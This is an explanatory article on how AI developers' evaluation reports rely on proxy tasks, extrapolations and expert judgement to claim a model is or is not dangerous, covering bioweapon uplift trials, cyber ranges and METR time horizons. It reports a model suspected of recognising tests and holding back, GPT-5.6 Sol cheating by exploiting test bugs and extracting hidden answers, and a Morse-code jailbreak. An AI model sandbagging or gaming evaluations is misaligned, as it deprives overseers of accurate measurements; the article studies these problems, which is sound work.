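# How AI evaluation reports disclose assumed and proxy inputs, and how regulators judge them

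## From a test score to a claim about risk

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and publish the results with a judgement of how dangerous the model is. That judgement is based only partly on direct measurement. It also relies on scores from harmless stand-in tasks, trends extrapolated beyond the data, and figures from experts or employees.

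### The documents and their readers

An evaluation report, written by the developer or an outside tester, describes one set of tests and their results. A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies the release of a particular model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers capabilities, safeguards and behaviour in more than 200 pages.

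In a risk report, a company covers all of its models and protections and argues for an overall level of risk. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under its current safety policy, which provides for a new one every three to six months. It rated four dangers, including sabotage by AI models and the production of biological weapons, between "very low" and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In the August 2026 edition's section on models that act against their developers' intentions, Anthropic sets out eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. One claim is that the company's own analysis of the threats is sufficient.

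Formats differ between companies. Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report for its model Gemini 4 Argon, by the commentator thezvi's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In the European Union, companies that have signed a voluntary Code of Practice must also give the supervising authority a Model Report justifying why they consider a model's risks acceptable.

The first readers are inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review the outcome, and a board committee may oversee it. Outside the company, authorities, customers and independent researchers read the published versions, though some researchers see more on terms the developer sets. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"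 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August edition for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. They worked only from the report's internal text, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Companies rely on these documents to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which protections. In April 2026, Anthropic explained in a system card that Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities had grown so much that it would not make the model generally available and would give it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

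### The chain from answers to a decision

In one trial in Anthropic's February report, for example, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, and a second group also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Link | In this trial | Usually measured? |
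|---|---|---|
| Answers to score | Graders mark the plans | Yes |
| Score to capability | Better plans on paper count as evidence that the model could help a real attacker | In part |
| Capability to harm | How many people would try, how often they would succeed, how many would die | Rarely |
| Harm to decision | The company compares the risk with what it is willing to accept | No, this is a choice |

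Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, against 25% for the control group. The ratio between the two, which Anthropic gives as 2.53, measures uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using an AI model. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the level that would call for its stronger protections. If the control score is treated as exact, the stated error allows ratios from 2.0 to about 3.0, both below and above 2.8. So even the measured link is uncertain, and it is more uncertain where the score is an expert's opinion. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts found the model's help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4.

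A test score reflects a model's capability only if the test resembles the real task and the model performs as well as it can. Improving that performance through prompting, tools, further training or more computing time is called model elicitation. A model that refuses to answer scores badly even if it could do the task, so for many of its biological tests Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the safeguards. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

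Different testers can also reach different results on the same model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's own high-level biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed a slight decline from the previous version, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. If he is right, the scores understate the model's capability.

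*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, defines capability separately from realised harm, which also depends on things the model does not control, including where it runs, what the user intends and which outputs a filter stops. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, express risk as the product of how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence is completed, and how much harm results. A capability test mainly helps estimate the probability that the sequence is completed.

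Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 even though the model's result in Anthropic's trial was below 2.8 and every participant's plan contained critical failures. After considering all its evidence, the company was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for those protections.

### Three kinds of unmeasured input

The final claim is about a quantity of interest, such as the chance that a model helps someone cause a given harm. An unmeasured input is any input to that claim that is not a direct measurement of what it stands for.

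A proxy measurement is a measurement of one thing used as evidence about another. To find out whether Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version on simulated people. The score fell in the range Anthropic associates with a harmful level of manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were not human.

An extrapolated value extends a measured pattern beyond the measured range. Anthropic plots the performance of its successive models, and in February 2026 its best estimate, held with low confidence, was that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year. If someone used such a curve to predict the ability of next year's model, the prediction would be an extrapolated value.

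An assumed value is a number or condition that comes from judgement, convention or expert opinion. One of Anthropic's internal test suites has a pass mark of 0.6, which represents the performance of an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer set this mark by judgement.

An input's type depends on what somebody measured. If they measured a different quantity, the input is a proxy measurement. If they measured the same quantity over a narrower range, it is an extrapolated value. If they measured nothing, it is an assumed value.

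Some inputs are both assumed and extrapolated. For the February report, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6, with better tooling, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The answers are assumed values because they are opinions. They are also extrapolated, because the staff were projecting from their experience of the existing model to a version with tools that did not yet exist. The first weakness calls for checking whether these people judge such questions well, and the second for checking whether three months of work on tooling could change what the model can do.

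### Why nobody measured it

Directly testing whether an AI system helps people cause harm would often be dangerous or illegal. A developer cannot, for example, ask volunteers to make a pathogen and count how many succeed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, therefore recommends ethically acceptable stand-in tasks, while acknowledging that performance on them does not always predict what people do in real situations. This is a problem of external validity, meaning how far a test result holds outside the test.

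Secrecy is another barrier, because a company cannot readily mark a model's answers on nuclear weapon design when the correct answers are classified. In its February report, Anthropic concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because it considers nuclear threats to be limited more by access to materials than by knowledge. It leaves nuclear risk to separate work with the US Department of Energy.

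Other events are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. Murray and colleagues note that little data exists on harm traceable to AI systems, and they get the missing figures from experts. The absence of biological attacks in recent years does, however, put an upper bound on how often they occur.

Developers cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so they look for precursor capabilities, which are simpler skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this approach assumes the simpler skill must come first and that the gap between the two is long enough for evaluators to notice and stop. It finds no rigorous justification for either assumption.

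Finally, a good test may take too much effort to run. Anthropic says that it may omit uplift trials for this reason when a model does not advance the frontier. Reports therefore sometimes reuse a result from an older model. The February report lists 2.53 for Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, but the figure comes from a trial of the older Opus 4, which Anthropic did not repeat. A stronger model would probably score higher. Opus 4.6 already had the stronger protections, so reusing the figure did little harm to the decision about protections, but it is a poor guide to how much more uplift the newer model gives.

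### Capability thresholds and rule-out claims

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer commits to particular precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and it requires such safeguards during development as well for a model that reaches "Critical", whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons (CB-1) and for novel ones (CB-2). The EU's Code of Practice lets developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to define their criteria beforehand. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this prevents developers from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release.

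Murray and colleagues stress that thresholds of this type are inherently limited because they mark a level of capability and do not measure the risk itself. Such thresholds are popular because capability, at least, can be tested.

Developers often use the tests to make a rule-out claim, arguing that a model sits below a threshold because its failure shows it lacks the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart set two conditions for that inference. First, any model able to do the dangerous task must also be able to do the proxy task. Otherwise an attacker could take a route that avoids the tested skill, and failure on the test would not show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Second, the failure must reflect inability, not poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance. They think evaluators might be able to defend both conditions for human misuse, given enough knowledge of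 how attackers work, but they see no way to do so at present for AI systems that act on their own. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more broadly that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that gave bomb-building instructions when the request came in Morse code, a flaw that came to light only after release.

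A developer may also find that it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

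When a score is close to the pass mark, a single unmeasured input can change the result. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on the test suite, where the pass mark was 0.6. If the designer had chosen 0.65, the same answers would have counted as evidence that the model fell short of an entry-level researcher. Because the model passed, the suite could no longer support that claim, which then depended more on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the standard. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and judged the survey to be weak evidence, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

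A more recent dispute concerns whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's own progress, one of the criteria in the company's test for automated research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, issued in September, states that internal measures show no such doubling. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that in November METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as 3. It objects to Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 still does not cross the threshold. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi describes as similar in ability, so it does not settle the dispute. No direct measurement could settle it either, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI.

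Cases like these raise two questions. What must a developer disclose about an input it did not measure? And who decides whether that disclosure is enough: the developer, a reviewer working on the developer's terms, or a public authority?

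## Proxy measurements and when they support a conclusion

Whether a proxy measurement supports a claim about danger depends on how the proxy task relates to the dangerous task. The relation needed is different for a reassuring result than for an alarming one.

### What a failure and a pass can show

A rule-out claim concludes that a model cannot do a dangerous task because it cannot do a proxy task. This is valid only if success on the proxy is necessary, meaning that any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. The claim that a model is dangerous because it can do the proxy task is valid only if success on the proxy is sufficient for the dangerous task. A proxy can meet either condition without meeting the other.

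Suppose the dangerous task is breaking into a company's network, and the proxy is finding a flaw in a piece of software. A model that cannot find the flaw might still get in with a stolen password. For that model, D is true and P is false, so failing the proxy does not rule out D. Testers can add proxies for using stolen passwords and deceiving employees, but the list must then be complete, meaning that D implies the model can do at least one of the listed tasks. The model must also fail all of them. Completeness is especially hard to defend for an AI system acting on its own because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, it may notice routes that humans do not.

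The opposite error can also occur if a model finds the flaw but cannot use it, so that P is true and D is false.

A pass on a harder test is better evidence of a dangerous ability, but a failure is weaker evidence of safety, because a dangerous model that would almost certainly pass an easy test may well fail a hard one. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), describes how OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. A pass on the new version is better evidence of ability, but a failure may be weaker evidence of safety, because a knowledgeable user who can pick out the right suggestion from several does not need the model to produce it unaided.

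In practice both relations have exceptions, so a test result only changes the probability that a model has the capability. In an invented example, a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability before the test. The proxy test is passed by 95% of models with the capability and 10% of models without it. A failure lowers the chance to about 1.4%, and a pass raises it to about 70%. If only half of the models with the capability pass, because of an alternative route, a failure lowers the chance only to about 12%. If instead half of the models without the capability pass, a pass raises the chance only to about 32%.

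To estimate how often dangerous models pass a proxy test, testers would need several models they already knew to be dangerous. Without them, a developer has to argue from knowledge of the task that any dangerous model would pass.

### Conditions for the main proxies

Each of the proxies below needs one condition for a rule-out claim and another for a claim of danger.

| Proxy | A failure supports a rule-out claim if | A pass shows danger if |
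|---|---|---|
| Written questions, for practical laboratory help | A model able to give useful help would also answer the questions | A person with those answers could do the laboratory work |
| Public problems, for classified ones | A model able to solve the classified problem would also solve the public one | The classified problem needs no further knowledge or skill |
| A simulated network, for a real one | A model able to attack the real network would also succeed in the simulation | Real defences would not stop the same attack |
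| A version without safety training, for a stolen or jailbroken model | Attackers could not get more out of the model than the testers did | Attackers could remove or avoid the safeguards as thoroughly |
| Novices in a study, for real attackers | Real attackers would gain no more from the model than the novices did | Real attackers could also complete whatever the study left out |

The Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, two of the written tests in use, cover factual knowledge and short digital tasks but not manual skill, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Experts also write many such questions in technical terms. A high score therefore shows what the model can tell someone who already knows what to ask, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer.

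When a public problem stands in for a classified one, someone with access to both has to compare their difficulty. Failure on the public problem supports the conclusion that the model would fail the classified one only if the public problem is no harder. A pass supports the conclusion that it would succeed only if the public problem is no easier. Outside readers cannot repeat the comparison and must trust the person who made it.

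Developers test versions without safety training because a refusal would not stop someone who had stolen the model or found a jailbreak, a way of getting it to ignore its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting only on the protected version makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak after release. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators may also need to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on particular tasks, while the public has only monitored access. This advantage makes it plausible that testers got at least as much out of the model as a user could. The argument is less convincing for theft, because a thief can also fine-tune the model and has no deadline.

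### A trial in a physical laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 in the control group could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the current frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand.

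The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants worked alone, received no protocols and had to identify the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

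Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% (P = 0.059). It also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished, the researchers ran an unplanned (post-hoc) analysis of the combined data from all five tasks. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability (the 95% credible interval) that the true figure lies between 0.74, a moderate reduction, and 2.62, more than a doubling.

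The researchers had chosen AI models that did well on written biology tests, but the models did not bring a large improvement in the core laboratory work. This is evidence that good written results are not sufficient for practical uplift among beginners. The trial did not test whether good written results are necessary, because it included no comparison with models that scored badly, so a developer cannot use it to show that a low written score is reassuring.

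Anthropic's plan-writing trial gave a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, which belongs to one of the model families that participants in the laboratory trial could use. The two results do not contradict each other, because the trials had different people and tasks, and 2.53 is just inside the laboratory trial's interval. But a reader who saw only the plan-writing figure could easily expect more practical help than the laboratory trial measured.

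The participants' conversations with the models suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. But those who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues think written tests may overstate how much AI helps untrained novices, and that their own trial may understate what more proficient novices could achieve.

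The trial also had low statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore does not show that the models gave no help.

The trial is itself a proxy for an attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately, and the DNA task was simpler than the real equivalent. These differences made success easier than for an attacker starting from nothing, but a real attacker might have more experience, more time or expert help.

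Finally, the trial used models from mid-2025. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. A developer reporting on a model released in late 2026 can cite the trial as a reason to doubt that written scores translate into laboratory success, but the trial does not show how much uplift the newer model gives.

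### Simulated networks and real ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study that reuses data from this range, groups the steps into nine milestones so that a model gets credit for partial progress.

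In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* gives May results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI announced results on a harder range, Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for the two models that succeeded on it.

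| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
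| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones, so AISI said the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An attacker who already had access to those systems could skip that part, so a model could help with the dangerous task without being able to complete all of Cooling Tower. The newer version then completed it. A rule-out claim based on the April result would have needed revision within weeks, even though no new model had been released.

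The successes on The Last Ones support a limited claim. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. It could not be sure about well-defended networks because the range had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and did not penalize models for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI listed the same differences from real networks when it later tested open-weight models, which anyone can download.

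Zero Energy removes some of them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models therefore had to find routes that the designers had not prepared, as an attacker on a real network would. The other differences that AISI acknowledges, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them, include the following:

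- The range had automated protection on individual machines, but no security team or other incident response.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features, because it did not work well with the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud identity services, which most organisations use.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines.

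AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary user could do with them.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This claim concerns the models' abilities, which better tools or a larger budget might have revealed more fully. It does not set a minimum for the chance of a successful attack on a real company, where a security team could notice the intrusion. The configuration error also weakens the claim somewhat, because it gave the models an unintended head start.

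Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the design of the range, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also noted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Success in the simulation is therefore stronger evidence that AI could break into a company with weaker protection and nobody watching the network.

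This also limits what GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows. If many real networks are easier to attack than Zero Energy, a model that can't solve Zero Energy could still be dangerous to them.

### Why a proxy can read low

Weak elicitation can make a model fail a test that it could have passed. In its suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes results comparable over time, but AISI says the results understate what models can do because of the limit and its simple agent scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it. On the cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would still improve beyond that. A failure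 under a limit shows only what the model cannot do with that budget, so a claim that rules out a capability has to consider the budget an attacker would have.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. Even after ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. An attacker may need only one success, and repeated attempts can be affordable. Zorz gives a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

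A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. This can happen only if the test differs detectably from ordinary use and the model tends to respond to that difference by underperforming. Giving such a model more tokens may not raise its score. Testers can try to make the test look more like ordinary use, or fine-tune the model on the task, but a score that stays low afterwards does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

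To rule out misuse, testers have to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. Ruling out harm by an AI system acting on its own requires them to get close to the limit of what the system can do. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to state and justify any assumption that testing has gone this far, partly because such assumptions are hard to defend.

Under-elicitation mainly weakens rule-out claims, because it does not make a model pass a test beyond its ability. Other errors can raise a score. For example, if test questions and answers have leaked into the training data, a model may repeat answers it could not have worked out.

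When a test has become too easy, close scores are weak evidence for a developer's claim that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum on many early cyber tests. Those scores gave little sign that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, the code attackers use to take advantage of a flaw. Newer and harder tests showed the gap.

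### Checking a proxy against outcomes

To validate a proxy, researchers need to measure both the proxy and the outcome for several models, much as medical researchers check a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test, against patients' recovery. A rule-out claim infers from a model's failure on the proxy that it would also do badly on the outcome. The important cases for such a claim are therefore models that fail the proxy and still do well on the outcome, because they show that success on the proxy is not necessary. The opposite cases, where models pass the proxy but do badly on the outcome, show that success on the proxy is not sufficient.

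The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides a check of the second type, but participants could switch freely between models, so there is no separate laboratory result for each model to compare with its written score. Researchers could get these results by giving different groups different models, but each group would need about 300 people, roughly four times as many as in the trial, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. This estimate uses a standard sample-size formula and takes the control group's completion rate as the baseline.

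Reviewing a test's design takes less work and can reveal that the test's answers are public or its scope is unclear, but it cannot show that a well-designed test predicts harm. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined the public documentation of 26 widely used benchmarks and identified 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision. They scored each benchmark in several areas, including correctness, coverage and how long it would remain useful, and all 26 had significant risks in at least one area. The scores depend on expert judgement, and when five of the researchers rated the same benchmark separately, they agreed only moderately.

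In cybersecurity, researchers can sometimes test models on a real system instead of a simulation. In April 2026, AISI said it would track how AI-assisted vulnerability searches and authorised test attacks perform on real systems. In a separate two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, a defended cloud environment of a kind its ranges lack. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise shows that models can help find weaknesses outside a range, but people were working with the models, and finding a weakness is only part of an attack. To validate the ranges, AISI would have to test models with different range scores on the same real system and see whether the higher-scoring ones got further.

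Real attacks are another source of outcomes. The Straits Times reported in December 2026 that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Investigators could compare such attacks with test results if they knew which model the attackers had used and what it had contributed. Even one successful attack that depended on a model that had failed the relevant proxy test would show that a model can enable such an attack without passing that test.

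## Extrapolated values beyond the tested range

Testers run existing models on tasks up to a certain length and repeat each task a limited number of times. Risk claims often concern harder tasks, rarer events or later models. Extrapolating to these cases, much as toxicologists do from animals to humans, is reliable only if whatever produced the measured pattern stays the same outside the tested range.

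| Extension | Example | What must stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| To harder tasks | Predicting success on 100-hour tasks from results on 8-hour tasks | How fast success falls as tasks get longer, and how closely length tracks difficulty |
| To higher reliability | Predicting which tasks a model completes 99% of the time from those it completes half the time | The shape of the curve on easy tasks, where failures are few |
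| To rarer events | Limiting the failure rate over millions of uses after 1,000 clean trials | The mix of situations, and the chance of failure in each |
| To future models | Predicting next year's model from past growth | The rate of progress and whatever drives it |

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expresses a model's ability as the length of task the model can complete, where length means the time a skilled human needs. METR times people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the passes and failures. The curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a March analysis of its own modelling assumptions, can be written as

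p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are values fitted separately for each model. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task time. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

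If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.6 per doubling, the natural logarithm of its odds of success falls by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. In the formula, β is then 0.6 divided by ln 2, or about 0.87. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 divided by 0.6 is about 2.3, so the task has to be about 2.3 doublings shorter than 16 hours, which gives an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours.

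The same curve gives a 99% horizon of just under 5 minutes. If the slope were 0.8, the 80% horizon would rise by half, to 4.8 hours, but the 99% horizon would almost quadruple, to 18 minutes. A small error in the slope therefore causes a large error in the horizon at high reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks its results, explains that an accurate value would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are similar to each other.

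A 50% horizon also describes average performance, so a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length may be far from even. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon is therefore little help in predicting whether it can do a particular two-hour task.

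The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task in the suite might take an experienced employee much less time. In January, one of the original researchers warned in METR (2026) that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

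### Few tasks at the top of the scale

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, five take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the curve's position therefore depends heavily on results from shorter tasks and on the assumption that success keeps falling in the same way as tasks get longer.

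The same problem existed a year earlier at shorter time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons of 2025's leading models rose through the one-to-four-hour range, where the suite then had only 14 tasks.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included a regularisation penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones, and generally raised 80% horizons. METR then tested how other defensible choices would change the results. Claude Opus 4.6's result was the most sensitive because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite's range.

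| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

Counterintuitively, giving Opus 4.6 extra passes lowers its score in the second row. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which keeps it above 50% for longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A model's results on tasks of a few minutes can therefore move its estimated horizon by three hours.

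The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

The adjustment for errors in human task times is itself an extrapolation. METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It advises against relying much on the exact figures. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Most of its alternative estimates fall within its published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction.

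Most of METR's alternatives lower the recent 50% horizons, but other corrections raise them. When METR averages human times, it leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for these people, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

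### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon from the same test runs. The model had often cheated, which by METR's definition means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

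METR's standard method, which treats a cheating attempt as a failure, gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving those attempts out gives about 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Treating the attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

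The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. Even at the fastest growth rate METR has fitted, that much progress would take more than a year. Neither extreme is clearly right for a risk claim. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. But finding the answer file does not show that the model could do the work without one.

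METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable use of other evidence, but when testers use the trend to judge which measurement is plausible, that measurement can no longer serve as an independent check on the trend. Testers could then easily dismiss a sudden jump in ability as a measurement problem.

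### Newer measurements and real research work

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. As of August, it had added no models since. When METR (2026) did a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it tested the model's capabilities on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess.

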